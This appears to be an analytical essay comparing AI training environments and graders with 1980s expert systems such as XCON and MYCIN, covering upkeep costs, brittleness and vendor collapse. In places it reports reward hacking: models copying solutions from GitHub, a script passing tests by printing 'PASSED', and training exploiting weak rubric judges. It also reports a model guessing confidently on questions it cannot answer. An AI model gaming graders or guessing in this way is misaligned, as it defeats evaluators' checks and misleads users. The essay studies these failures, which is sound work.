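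The repairs show that a grader can need a lot of skilled labour even after wide use has exposed many of its faults. Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours judging the 200 tasks that AI-assisted audits had flagged, or about two hours per task. When one of them changed an instruction, another had to solve the task from the new text alone. Dan and colleagues also had to stop models from cheating. One leading model had copied solutions from the website GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved, and it still solved only 237 of those once they blocked the site. A script that did none of the work could get full marks by replacing the Python program with one that printed "PASSED".

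Many coding environments, like these benchmarks, consist of a repository and a set of tests. Gupta and Joshi report that a program searching for weaknesses got a patch known to be wrong past the tests in 28.5 percent of sampled SWE-bench Verified tasks. It did so in at least 25 percent of tasks in R2E-Gym, a collection built for training. These are shares of tasks with a flaw in the grader. They can't serve as *f* in the formula above, because a model may never find the flaw or may exploit it in every attempt.

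A patch can pass sound tests and still be bad. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four project maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written patches without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. They would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests, even after an adjustment for inconsistency between reviewers. Some patches didn't fix the problem or broke other code, while others were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from 2025, and none of the models could revise its patch after criticism, as a human contributor would. The reviewers also accepted only 68 percent of the original human patches, all of which the projects had adopted. If maintainers of the same project disagree this often, no grader can match all of them.

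### Rubrics and model judges

When no program can check the work, a language model can judge it against a rubric, which is a list of criteria, each worth some points. A rubric for medical advice might award points for naming a drug's main side effect and for telling the patient when to see a doctor. The specialist who writes the rubric has to say what a good answer contains, but not how to arrive at it.

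In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on medical and science questions using either a weak or a strong judge. They compared each judge's verdicts with those of a panel of three leading models. At the start, 10.3 percent of the weak judge's verdicts on medical criteria gave credit that the panel refused. As training went on, the model learned to earn more of this undeserved credit. Among the medical criteria that the weak judge newly marked as satisfied, the share that the whole panel rejected rose from 39 to 65 percent. With the strong judge, the share stayed between 15 and 21 percent. A typical mistake by the weak judge was to give credit for a two-part criterion when the answer covered only one part.

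The strong judge could not make up for what the rubrics left out. Judges using the rubric preferred the trained model's answers, but judges assessing overall quality without it preferred the original model's. Training had made the answers more complete, but less accurate and less concise. The rubrics had rewarded answers for including the right points without doing enough to discourage wrong or unnecessary ones, much as the checker for the computer order did not account for heat.

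A good rubric may also require knowing how to do the task. Gupta and Joshi report that models scored 32.0 on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, when trained with rubrics written without a reference answer, and 35.9 when the rubrics were written with one. In such cases the expert has to produce a good answer before the model can practise, so writing a grader saves the expert less work.

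Model judges can agree with experts fairly well when the criteria are specific. In *LexRubric* (2026), a judge agreed with legal experts on about 79 percent of items. In *FinResearchBench II* (2026), model judges agreed with financial analysts 85 percent of the time, while the analysts agreed with each other 81 percent of the time. Agreement is lower when the criteria are vaguer. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026), models' scores followed people's 88 percent as closely as people's scores followed each other's on a rubric with checkable criteria, but only 58 and 66 percent as closely on two subjective rubrics. Rewording a rubric may not help. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), clearer wording made model judges agree more with each other but not with people, so agreement among judges doesn't prove that a rubric expresses what the expert meant. The answers in all these comparisons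 came from models that had not trained against the judge, which makes them easier to grade than the answers Mahmoud and colleagues studied.

Will Brown (2026) suggests two ways around the problem in *Reinforcement Learning without Verifiable Rewards*, a talk about Prime Intellect's training tools. One is to work backwards from a known answer. A builder can write a question from a passage in a document, then make the model find the passage among thousands of others. The other is to look at finished attempts and turn the mistakes into new criteria. An expert who can't define a good report in advance may still be able to say what is wrong with a finished one, so a grader can capture some tacit knowledge. MYCIN's specialists did something similar when they tried new cases until one went wrong.

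This makes writing a grader a long process of revision that the builder can't complete in advance. Brown warns that some faults appear only once training starts, and recommends small training runs as part of designing an environment. The work also needs supervision. One founder told Barber and Denain that finding experts isn't that hard, but that managing them and checking the quality of their tasks holds production back.

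## What did XCON cost to maintain, and do training environments decay the same way?

Digital Equipment Corporation went on revising XCON for years after the program was good enough to use. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) reports that XCON had 6,200 rules by 1987 and that about half of them changed every year, which is roughly 3,100 rules a year, or 12 every working day. Training environments need upkeep too, but a lab can stop using an environment once a model has learned from it, whereas Digital needed XCON's rules for every new order.

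### From prototype to factory

Digital's customers chose their own combinations of components, so most of the computers it sold were one of a kind. Orders often lacked a necessary part, and technical editors had to catch these omissions and work out where everything went before the factory could assemble the machine. Digital had tried several times to write a conventional program for the job and failed. In December 1978, John McDermott and a colleague, both from Carnegie Mellon University, proposed an expert system. McDermott recalls in *The Formative Years* that the manager in charge wanted to believe them but wasn't convinced enough to pay, so they offered to build a prototype first.

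The prototype, called R1 until Digital renamed it XCON, took about three person-months to build and had 250 rules by April 1979. It could handle simple orders, and McDermott guessed that it had half the knowledge it needed. Digital's experts then reviewed its output and explained what was wrong, and by September it had 750 rules, with twice as many for special cases as for the basic task.

XCON worked forwards from the order, whereas MYCIN worked backwards from a goal. XCON kept a store of facts about the order and the layout so far. At each step it found the rules whose conditions matched those facts, picked one and carried it out, which changed the facts and made other rules match. *Introduction to Knowledge Systems* (Stefik, 1995) prints two rules for assigning a power supply when the cabinet has room for one. If no H7101 regulator is available, one rule adds one to the order. The other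 rule then puts the regulator and the power supply in the cabinet. A typical order took about 1,000 steps.

When two rules matched and one had all of the other's conditions plus more, the software chose the more specific rule. An engineer could therefore handle an exception by adding a rule, without changing the general one.

In autumn 1979 six experts checked XCON's layouts for 50 recent orders. They found 12 mistakes, all easy to fix, and ten concerned details that human configurers didn't work out at all. Digital put the program into regular use in January 1980 and expected it to get at least 90 percent of orders right before long. But the 50 test orders had been too few to expose most of the exceptions, and from May to December factory staff filed problem reports on about 40 percent of orders. The causes were divided fairly evenly among wrong component data, wrong rules, missing rules,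 errors in entering the order, and false alarms, so XCON's own rules and data were at fault in perhaps a quarter of orders.

McDermott gives the rule counts up to 1980. KubeDojo's *The Rule-Based Fortune* gives the counts for 1982 and 1983, drawing on a 1984 retrospective by Judith Bachant and McDermott. Stefik takes the 1989 figures from *Expert systems for configuration at Digital*, a retrospective by Barker and O'Connor, who were experts at Digital.

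| Date | Rules | Components described |
|---|---|---|
| April 1979 | 250 | under 100 |
| September 1979 | 750 | 420 |
| June 1980 | 500 | – |
| December 1980 | 850 | – |
| 1982 | 2,000 | – |
| November 1983 | 3,300 | 5,500 |
| 1987 | 6,200 | – |
| 1989 | 17,500 | over 31,000 |

The drop in 1980 came from a rewrite that took McDermott and three colleagues about four person-months. The new version did more with a third fewer rules. Part of the reduction came from a better programming language and the removal of unnecessary checks, but about 150 rules disappeared because the team merged duplicates, replaced groups of special rules with general ones and simplified the program's strategies. McDermott concluded that adding knowledge bit by bit makes a program convoluted and harder for people to maintain, and he expected that XCON would need rewriting more than once.

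### Why so many rules changed

XCON grew mostly because people found it useful and asked for more. In the second half of 1980 it went from 500 rules to 850, and only about 100 of the new rules supplied knowledge that problem reports had shown to be missing. The other 250 let it do new things. When an order was incomplete, the factory assembled what it could while someone contacted the customer, so the factory needed layouts both with and without the missing parts. Some customers bought many nearly identical machines and wanted them configured in their own way. Sales offices would need floor plans, which also determined how long the cables had to be.

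New products added to the work of maintaining XCON. By November 1983, KubeDojo reports, XCON could configure every Digital system that sold in significant volume, and each new option for any of them could require new component data and rules. In *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing*, Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues (1993) report that in AT&T's program for configuring telephone equipment, the knowledge about some products changed almost as fast as XCON's. The program stored most of this knowledge as product descriptions, which the software could check for contradictions. This made changes easier but no less frequent, which suggests that many of the changes to XCON came from Digital's product line and would have been necessary in any program that had to keep up with it. AT&T's engineers couldn't choose when to make the changes, because a configurator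 that has no data on a new product can't produce a valid order for it.

XCON's design made each change harder. It processed an order in six stages: checking for gross errors, filling the main cabinets, filling the expansion cabinets, adding panels, planning the floor layout and choosing the cables. The designers arranged the stages so that XCON would rarely have to undo a decision. This greatly reduced searching, but the rules for early stages had to account for problems in later ones.

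Suppose Digital brings out a disk controller that takes up two slots instead of one, and an engineer changes the rule that places it. An earlier rule, which decides how many boxes the cabinets must hold, may still assume one slot, and the panels and cables depend on the number of boxes. Stefik says such long-range interactions make the rules complex to maintain. *Using Polymorphism to Improve Expert Systems Maintainability* (Yen, Juang and MacGregor, 1991) calls the maintenance a "nightmare" and says a more basic difficulty in large rule-based systems is that engineers often can't tell what a rule is for.

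### What the upkeep cost

Polit thought maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system. The group that Digital set up for XCON in 1980 had 12 people: a manager, three who collected component data, five who worked on the rules, and three who helped other departments fit the program into their work. The five who worked on the rules each needed about three months to become proficient in the programming language. The group had no time to maintain Digital's second expert system, XSEL, which helped sales staff choose components, so the company had to train more people.

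Two rates of work give a rough range for the labour in 1987. Adding the second layout for incomplete orders took about 50 rules and less than a person-month. At that rate, changing 3,100 rules would take about five person-years. At the rate Bobrow and colleagues give, 50 person-years for some 2,800 additional rules, it would take about 55. The low estimate is too low because the engineers who added the layout could leave nearly all the old rules alone. The high estimate is probably too high because the 50 person-years also covered revisions to existing rules.

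Even with the high estimate, maintaining the rules cost only about $8 million a year, assuming $150,000 per person-year, which is generous for the 1980s. Time's *Putting Knowledge to Work* estimates that XCON saved $25 million a year. Any such figure depends on a guess about what Digital would have spent without the program, but it would have to be three times too high before labour on the rules cancelled the benefit. XCON was therefore very probably worth maintaining, despite the expense. Its upkeep is a warning mainly for anyone who wants to extend the method to thousands of jobs, since automating many of them would save much less money.

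### What RIME changed

Digital responded to the maintenance problem by developing RIME, a new rule language with guidelines for organising a program, and began rewriting XCON in it. In the old version, the knowledge needed for a decision such as choosing a box for a component was scattered over many rules, sometimes in several copies. RIME gave each kind of decision, such as selecting a device, a container or a position inside the container, its own named place in the program. An engineer who needed to change how XCON chose containers would know where to find the relevant rules. For each decision, the rules proposed options, eliminated the worse ones, selected one and carried it out, always in that order.

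Soloway and colleagues assessed how much easier the new version could be to maintain while Digital was still writing it, so they had no record of years of use to judge. By Stefik's figures for 1989, about 40 percent of the knowledge base changed each year. With 17,500 rules, that would be 7,000 a year, more than twice as many as in 1987. RIME may still have made each change easier, and dividing decisions into separate steps may itself have increased the number of rules. The increase in two years is also so large that the two counts may not cover the same set of programs. In any rule language, though, Digital would have had to update the rules as it brought out new computers.

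### How environments age

The training environment most like XCON is a clone of a commercial application, which becomes outdated as the software company changes the original. The amount of software to copy is also growing. One founder told Barber and Denain that coding environments used to consist of a repository and some tests, but have begun to include programmers' tools, such as GitHub, the project tracker Linear and a code editor. Each of these products changes on its own schedule, much as each line of Digital's computers did.

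However, a lab can often leave a clone out of date. XCON needed a current parts list to configure new orders, but a model can still learn to make a pivot table in last year's version of a spreadsheet program. Coding environments fix the repository at one version, and many environments come as containers, which package a program with everything it needs to run, so they should behave the same way in two years. Mathematics problems don't go out of date. The main exceptions are environments that call live outside services, which nobody can freeze, and tasks meant to teach the details of a current product.

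Exploits age an environment in a different way, because the environment can stay the same while the model changes. A grader may be sound enough for a model that never looks for shortcuts and useless for a successor that does. Dan and colleagues had to block one such shortcut, copying from GitHub, in SWE-Bench Pro. Most of their other repairs fixed faults that had been there from the start. Those repairs were part of building the tasks, done late, so they are little guide to how fast good tasks decay.

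Tasks also become too easy. The suggestion to drop a task at about a 70 percent success rate is a choice about where to use computing power, because almost every batch of 64 attempts at that rate still includes some failures to learn from. At a 99 percent success rate, about half of all batches contain no failures. Tasks that were too hard can also become learnable, so a lab has reason to keep some that are currently too hard to be useful.

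### Where the comparison with XCON breaks down

After a lab retires an environment, any skill a model learned from it remains in the model's weights, and the lab can train later models on successful attempts it saved. By contrast, Digital could retire an XCON rule only when no order would need it again.

Training environments also interfere with each other less than XCON's rules did. Those rules all worked on the same store of facts, so changing one could alter what another did. Changing one task's grader doesn't affect the graders for other tasks, so repair work should stay roughly proportional to the number of tasks. This is less true when hundreds of tasks share a single clone. If a builder updates how the clone calculates totals, every reference solution that contains a total needs checking.

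XCON was easier to maintain than a training environment in one respect. Once an engineer corrected a rule, the program stopped making that mistake from the next order on. Correcting a grader doesn't remove bad habits the model has already learned from it, so the lab may also have to train them away.

Digital also learned of problems quickly, because the people assembling the computers reported them on a form. McDermott considered these reports extremely valuable for continuously testing the program. Someone who builds a training environment may never hear about its faults. When asked whether customers used the company's environments for reinforcement learning or to produce examples for a model to copy, one founder said it would be hard to answer. An outdated clone of an application may only make a model slightly worse at using the current version, with no failed order to reveal the problem.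 Someone then has to trace that weakness back to one environment among thousands.

### An illustrative budget

Suppose a lab owns clones of 100 business applications, with 200 tasks for each. If each clone costs $100,000 and each task $1,000, both within the price ranges that Barber and Denain report, the whole collection costs $30 million. The rates of change below are illustrative assumptions.

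| Work in one year | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Updating the clones | 20% of their original cost | $2 million |
| Repairing tasks that the updates break | 10% of tasks, at $500 each | $1 million |
| Closing exploits | 10% of tasks, at $500 each | $1 million |
| Replacing tasks that have become too easy | 40% of tasks, at $1,000 each | $8 million |

The total is $12 million, or 40 percent of what the collection cost to build. Two-thirds of it pays for new tasks, which let the model practise things it can't yet do reliably. The remaining $4 million, about 13 percent of the build cost, pays for maintaining the existing collection.

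The result depends most on how fast models improve. If 80 percent of tasks become too easy within a year, and harder replacements cost $2,000 each, replacing them costs $32 million, more than the original collection. Rebuilding every clone from scratch each year would cost only $10 million. Closing exploits looks like good value, since repairing 2,000 exploitable tasks costs $1 million, while training on them puts $4.8 million of computing at risk, at Mechanize's estimate of $2,400 per task.

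Upkeep can also limit how large a collection grows. If yearly upkeep costs a share *u* of the original price, a yearly budget *B* can maintain a collection worth at most *B*/*u*, at which point upkeep takes the whole budget. For a program like XCON, where half the rules changed every year, *u* would be 25 percent if changing a rule cost half as much as writing one. The program would stop growing once it contained four years' worth of work. At the 13 percent in the example, a lab that kept every environment up to date would reach the limit after about seven and a half years' worth.

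A lab that retires environments can avoid this limit, because the model can keep gaining skills while the collection stays the same size. This works only if new models don't have to practise everything again in up-to-date clones, which would put the lab in much the same position as Digital. If a new model can already do most of the old tasks before it starts practising, or can learn from the old versions, the lab can leave those environments in storage and spend the money on new ones.

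## Are environment-trained models brittle in the way expert systems were?

A lab can set aside old environments only if its models can handle work that differs from what they practised. Expert systems handled unfamiliar cases badly, and their critics called them brittle. Current models are less brittle in one important way, because they learned a great deal from text before training in any environment and can draw on that knowledge. But their weak spots are harder to predict than an expert system's, and they often give no warning when they reach one.

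### What MYCIN could not notice

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, called expert systems "brittle" because they were hard to extend beyond the scope their designers had in mind and usually didn't detect their own limits. The main example in McCarthy (1984), *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, is MYCIN's advice on cholera. For a patient with cholera bacteria in the intestines, MYCIN recommended two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely die of fluid loss from diarrhoea long before the two weeks were up.

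MYCIN had no way to represent that problem. Its rules covered bacteria, symptoms, tests, sites of infection, antibiotics and treatments, but not illness or death. Its certainty factors didn't help, because they measured how strongly the evidence pointed to a particular organism, and the organism here was not in doubt.

When a physician typed the name of a bacterium that MYCIN had no entry for, the program gave a limited warning by printing "unrecognized response". It would have done this for Legionella, which scientists came to understand only after the team had finished MYCIN. But a physician could also describe the new organism using properties the program recognized. Legionella is a gram-negative, aerobic rod, and the MYCIN rule described earlier assigns such organisms to the Enterobacteriaceae with a strength of 0.8, although Legionella belongs to a different family. If the physician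 was sure of all three properties, the rule would add 0.8 to this wrong conclusion, the same amount it would add to the correct conclusion for a patient with E. coli.

MYCIN would have needed some record of usual patients to detect an unusual one. McCarthy points out that it never compared the infections of two patients, which would also have made it hard to modify the program to learn from experience. Its builders could add a rule for any exception they thought of, such as cholera, but that rule would not help the program handle the next exception. Bobrow and colleagues observed that systems like MYCIN often left the limits of their knowledge unstated.

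How much this matters depends on the user. McCarthy thought MYCIN did reasonably well if the user had common sense and understood the program's limits, and a physician would presumably know to treat the diarrhoea. Some of the medical experts he consulted would have let doctors buy the program if someone kept it up to date, while others thought it was nowhere near usable outside experiments because it couldn't detect when a case was beyond its limits.

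### What people fall back on

In *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, Lenat and Feigenbaum (1987) compared an expert system's competence to a high plateau with a sheer drop at the edge. People's competence has limits too, but it is much broader and declines more gradually because they can fall back on increasingly general knowledge. For example, an engineer with an unfamiliar faulty circuit can apply general electronics, look up the components in a handbook, switch the device off and on, or hit it.

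Expert systems had no such layers. Lenat and Feigenbaum imagined a skin-disease program deciding that a ten-year-old car with reddish spots had measles. A program like that has no rule to check that the patient is alive, because its builders expected only people. In another of their examples, someone accidentally drills a hole through the base plate of a milling machine. Most people would realise that the machine can still take large parts but small ones might fall through. A typical factory-scheduling program describes the machine at only one level of detail, so it can't work out what the hole changes.

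Connecting hundreds of expert systems would not have helped much, because each builder had simplified time, space and people to suit one task, and the simplifications didn't fit together. Lenat and Feigenbaum concluded that joining the systems would require nearly all of people's shared common sense, which Lenat was trying to write down in Cyc. Environment builders also simplify the world in their own ways, but their tasks all train the same model, so nobody has to connect separate programs afterwards.

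McCarthy traced part of the trouble to the form of the rules. He noted that anyone who knows that colliding objects often make a noise can use this fact to make, avoid or explain a noise. But a rule contains a fact only as part of one procedure. MYCIN's rule against giving tetracycline to young children, for example, could not help explain why an adult had stained teeth.

John Holland, the computer scientist who invented genetic algorithms, made a similar diagnosis in 1986. According to *Escaping Brittleness*, You On AI Field Guide's short summary of his chapter, expert systems were brittle because people had written fixed rules that the program could not recombine to handle a new situation. Holland wanted programs to discover reusable building blocks for themselves. In the systems he proposed, many simple rules apply at once, those that lead to success grow stronger, and the program creates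 new rules by combining parts of strong ones. Reinforcement learning in environments also strengthens whatever succeeds. By Holland's argument, it will cure brittleness only if it strengthens general skills, such as checking a total against the raw data, that a model can combine in new ways.

### Where current models fail

A model's abilities are jagged when it is excellent at some tasks and poor at others that seem similar or easier to people. By late 2026, AI models had proved major results that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, but they were still poor at judging which of two research proposals was better.

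*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured this using AI safety research proposals written by a language model. For each research question, four researchers scored a set of three proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only scores the researchers felt strongly confident about and pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points, which left 92 pairs. The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the proposal the researchers preferred 60 percent of the time, against an estimated 77 percent for other researchers. With so few pairs, each model's score had a margin of error of about ten points, and almost all the models scored too close to 50 percent to rule out guessing.

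Fable 5 was right on 69 percent of the 74 pairs in which the two proposals addressed different research questions. If those pairs are part of the 92, as they appear to be, it got only about 4 of the other 18 right, which is worse than guessing. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that when both proposals address the same question, models give too much weight to how well each one answers it. This would be a consistent bias, which may be easier to correct than a general lack of judgment.

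The difference between mathematics and software engineering is much smaller. Barry and Lee (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, used Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 170 in mathematics, a record, and 164 in software engineering, three points behind Claude Fable 5.1. That lag depends on the choice of tests. In the same month, Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that evaluates models, found the two models level on its own coding index.

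Users report wider gaps. GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, was the first model to score 100 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games. The programmer Theo Browne, who tested the model early, nevertheless called it OpenAI's worst release ever. According to a November 2026 report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix), he also praised it for finding problems that other models missed when reviewing work, and for occasional brilliant new solutions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, writes that it can solve extremely hard problems but has extreme difficulty working out what the user wanted. These are impressions from people who chose their own tasks, and some users like the model. But the complaints concern the kind of fuzzy, unlisted skill that Newman expected companies to miss.

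### Sudden failures and general knowledge

Anyone who read MYCIN's rules carefully could see that they never mentioned fluids, but nobody can read a model's weights this way, so its gaps are usually found only in testing or use. A user who has watched a model prove a theorem has little reason to expect it to misjudge a simple request. In this respect, jagged abilities can be more dangerous than brittle rules, whose narrow scope is at least obvious.

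A model's failures can also be abrupt. In ARC-AGI-3, the player gets no instructions and has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes results closer to all or nothing than the foundation behind the games had expected. Once a leading model has understood how a game works, it generally needs about as few moves as people do, whereas the foundation had expected an AI to need many more even when it won. Before a model understands the game, being good at planning moves doesn't help it much.

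The games are also the best evidence that current models have some general ability to fall back on. People could solve every game, but R&D World reports that no leading model scored even 1 percent when the games first came out. GPT-6 Astra, in its better test set-up, used fewer moves than the median person on 96 percent of levels. It kept notes in its own compact code, recording where objects were, how long each mechanism was and which changes to make in what order. When it could also run programs, it wrote one to navigate a maze game with guards, then added others for combat and moving patrols. An expert system would have needed a person to write the rules for each game.

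This doesn't show that the model could cope with every unfamiliar situation. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, as ARC Prize acknowledges, and a real office often has neither. OpenAI may also have trained the model on similar games. Still, a program that can work out the rules of a new game and plan with them has much of what Lenat and Feigenbaum thought was missing.

In 1987 the two listed "If only our neural net were big enough" among the field's vain hopes. Yet large networks trained on text now recommend fluids for a cholera patient and can work out which parts would fall through a hole in a milling machine, without training in an environment for either task.

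### Whether the model signals doubt

General knowledge is less useful if a model gives a wrong answer as confidently as a right one. A language model can decline to answer instead, and tests can measure how often it does. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59 percent of the factual questions it could not answer correctly, although only one model answered more questions correctly. In October, the firm had measured a rate of 4 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

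Suppose two models each answer 60 out of 100 questions correctly. The first guesses on 59 percent of the other 40, so it gives about 24 wrong answers and is right only 72 percent of the time when it answers. The second guesses on 4 percent, so it gives one or two wrong answers and is right 97 percent of the time when it answers. A user can rely far more on the second model's answers, even though both models know the same amount.

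Companies' own figures can look quite different. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) reports that OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2 percent and, about three hours later, 2 percent. A hallucination rate depends on which questions the test includes and on whether it counts errors as a share of all answers or only of the questions the model couldn't answer. OpenAI's figure therefore doesn't show that the model rarely guesses when it doesn't know the answer.

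A grader can encourage guessing. If a right answer earns 1, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0, any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance. If a wrong answer instead costs *c* points, a guess with probability *p* of being right pays off only when

*p* − (1 − *p*)*c* > 0, or *p* > *c*/(1 + *c*).

With a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, the model should answer only if it is more likely right than wrong. An environment builder can therefore reward a model for expressing doubt without listing every subject it should be doubtful about. MYCIN's builders had no comparable method. But the builder has to include tasks where declining or asking is the right response, and the company has little reason to include them if a benchmark counts only correct answers.

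For everyday requests, models often signal doubt by asking the user a question. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes the model as better than earlier ones at filling routine gaps from context and at asking when the answer could change the result. Mowshowitz had thought models no longer had trouble understanding what users want, but sees the problem returning in GPT-6.2 Astra. If that is right, a company's models can lose such a skill between releases while their scores on hard problems rise.

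### Does training explain the pattern?

Models are strongest where companies can most easily train them, as Wei's verifier's law predicts. Judging a safety proposal often means forecasting the risks of AI systems that don't exist yet, so no program can score the judgment the way it can check a proof. Mowshowitz also finds GPT-6.2 Astra very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly, even when the user wanted something else, as one would expect after training with imperfect AI graders. But none of this evidence comes from an experiment that changed only the training, and the pattern has other possible causes.

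Checking also helps after training. Suppose a model has a 1 percent chance of proving a theorem in any one attempt. In 300 independent attempts, its chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 percent, and a proof checker can pick out the valid proof. Three hundred opinions about a research proposal are much less useful, because choosing the best one requires the judgment that the model lacks. A model could therefore seem much better at mathematics than at research judgment even if it were equally unreliable at both in a single attempt.

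The test set-up can also make a model look weaker than it is. GPT-6 Astra scored at most 62.7 percent on ARC Prize's semi-private games when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to write, but the same weights scored up to 99.9 percent when the software also preserved the model's hidden reasoning between moves. In the notes-only set-up, the model scored lower with a little reasoning (17.5 percent) than with none (35.2 percent), so a single poor score is weak evidence that a model lacks a skill.

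The research-proposal test may have a similar problem. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* estimated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and objected that Fable 5 did very little reasoning and couldn't search the web. More time might raise both the researchers' and Fable 5's scores, and it isn't obvious which would rise more. Disagreement among the researchers also limits how high any model could score. Fable 5 scored 10 points above the 50 percent expected from guessing, while the researchers' level was 27 points above it.

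Training models directly on research judgment would help separate these explanations. In *AI Research Preference Models* (2026), Foster, Weston, Foerster and colleagues train models to rank an AI research agent's candidate experiments before any of them run, so that the agent spends its limited computing time on the most promising ones. The experiments' results can be used to grade these rankings because they show which candidates were worth running. Many safety proposals have no such results, so a company would still need researchers' opinions to train a model to judge them.

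## Why did expert-system vendors collapse, and could environment vendors follow?

The companies that sold computers and software for building expert systems lost heavily between 1986 and 1988. Brittle programs only partly explain the losses, because many customers first got their expert systems working in those same years. A vendor can fail while its method succeeds, so the prospects of startups that sell training environments are separate from those of environment scaling.

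### The makers of Lisp machines

Most AI researchers wrote their programs in Lisp, a language that ran slowly on the ordinary computers of the 1970s. Researchers at MIT designed a computer specially for it, and in 1980 two companies, Symbolics and Lisp Machines Inc. (LMI), set out to sell such machines. The market was worth $200 million in 1986, according to *If It Works, It's Not AI* (Phillips, 1999), a history based on press reports and more than twenty interviews. Symbolics had 58 percent of the market and LMI had 13 percent.

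LMI raised about $40 million from investors but had sales of only $10 million in 1984, and it filed for bankruptcy in April 1987. Symbolics declined more slowly. Its product sales fell from $101.6 million in fiscal 1986 to $82.1 million and then $55.6 million (Graylin, Kjolaas and colleagues, *Symbolics, Inc*). Service income doubled to $25.5 million over the same period, which offset less than a third of the lost sales. A May 1988 news article, which Horton (1988) reposted to an online discussion group, reports six losing quarters in a row and a loss of over $25 million for fiscal 1987. Symbolics filed for bankruptcy in January 1993.

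### The sellers of tools

Other companies sold shells, which are expert systems without the rules. A shell supplies the inference engine and a format for the knowledge, and the customer adds the rules. The four best-known sellers were Teknowledge, IntelliCorp, Inference and Carnegie Group. IntelliCorp's main product cost about $60,000. By 1988 all four had lost money and cut staff, according to *Expert systems—the second wave* (Johnson, Hewett and colleagues, 1988), a market study by the consultancy Ovum.

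Teknowledge declined steeply after going public in March 1986 at 81 times its annualized earnings. Tech Monitor reports that it expected to lose about $2.9 million on sales of $20.5 million, apparently in the year to June 1987. It later lost $6.7 million in one quarter on sales of $3.8 million and, according to Tech Monitor, cut 60 of its 200 jobs and closed its direct sales operation.

The table draws on Phillips, apart from the figures for Symbolics.

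| Company | Founded | Sales and results | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolics | 1980 | Loss of over $25 million on sales of $104 million in fiscal 1987 | Bankrupt in 1993 |
| LMI | 1980 | Sales of $10 million in 1984 | Bankrupt in 1987 |
| Teknowledge | 1981 | Loss of $10 million on $14 million in 1988 | Merged around the end of 1988, profitable again by the end of 1994 |
| IntelliCorp | 1980 | Profit of almost $1 million on $22 million in 1989 | A $34 million sale fell through in 1991, and it moved into other business software |
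| Inference | 1979 | Raised about $30 million in venture capital | Moved into call-centre software, went public in 1995 |
| Carnegie Group | 1983 | No annual profit by 1989 | Sold for $35 million in 1998 |

The Lisp machine business collapsed, but "collapse" is a little strong for the tool sellers. They shrank, changed what they sold and disappointed their investors, though all four still existed in some form in 1999.

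### Which causes mattered most

Cheaper general-purpose computers explain most of the hardware collapse. The price of a Symbolics machine fell from $140,000 to $40,000 in about six years, but one of its designers told Phillips that it still cost about twice as much as a rival workstation from Sun. He thought the Symbolics machine was much better, but fewer and fewer customers needed its advantages. Sun and its competitors could spread the cost of each improvement over a much larger market. Symbolics was also running out of people to sell to. By 1988 there were about 7,000 Lisp machines, and one industry newsletter suspected there were fewer experienced Lisp programmers than machines.

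To save themselves, Carnegie Group and other tool sellers rewrote their tools in C, which ran well on ordinary computers, so their customers no longer needed a Lisp machine. Tech Monitor called this a "body blow" to Symbolics, which was laying off 160 people, or 17 percent of its staff.

Cheap software then undercut the tool sellers, as cheap hardware had undercut Symbolics. In the Computer History Museum's *AI* (2019), a transcript of a meeting of expert-system pioneers, Teknowledge and IntelliCorp co-founder Feigenbaum blames hubris. He says the companies thought their software was very hard to duplicate, and then a $99 program for personal computers did the same thing. That program, VP-Expert, had sold about 60,000 copies by the end of 1989, many of them to schools, according to Cutter Information Corp.'s *Where Does the U.S. Expert Systems Market Stand Now?* (1990). Teknowledge had to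 plan on selling its next product at 35 percent of the intended price.

Some customers learned to do without the vendors. At the chemical company DuPont, Ed Mahler bought the cheapest tools available and taught its chemists to write their own rules. Feigenbaum says this worked. Phillips says nearly the opposite, that most companies' computing departments could build little with a shell without help from the vendor's staff. Both accounts are plausible, because a chemist's small advisory program is much easier to build than one that has to work with a company's main databases. Either way, selling expensive shells was a poor business. Customers with simple problems didn't need them, and harder problems also required a lot of consulting, which can grow only as fast as a vendor hires consultants. Consulting brought in most of Inference's revenue and all of its profit from 1988 to 1990.

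Many projects also stopped at the prototype, which left customers with no reason to buy more copies. But this problem was easing while the vendors were losing money. In the second quarter of 1988, Ovum contacted 29 leading banks and found expert systems in operation at 19 of them. Of the 12 it studied closely, at least seven had put their systems into use within the past year. Cutter Information Corp. estimated that sales of mainframe tools doubled in 1989, from $11 million to $22 million. Both publishers served the industry and had reason to be hopeful, and Cutter admitted that its method was less than scientific. Still, stalled projects seem to explain the small size of the market better than they explain the fall in the leading vendors' sales.

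A small market was itself a disaster for companies that had prepared for a huge one. In 1986, forecasts for the 1990 AI market ranged from $2 billion to $12 billion, while actual revenues were around $400 million. Symbolics signed ten-year office leases that year and later couldn't find tenants for the space it didn't need.

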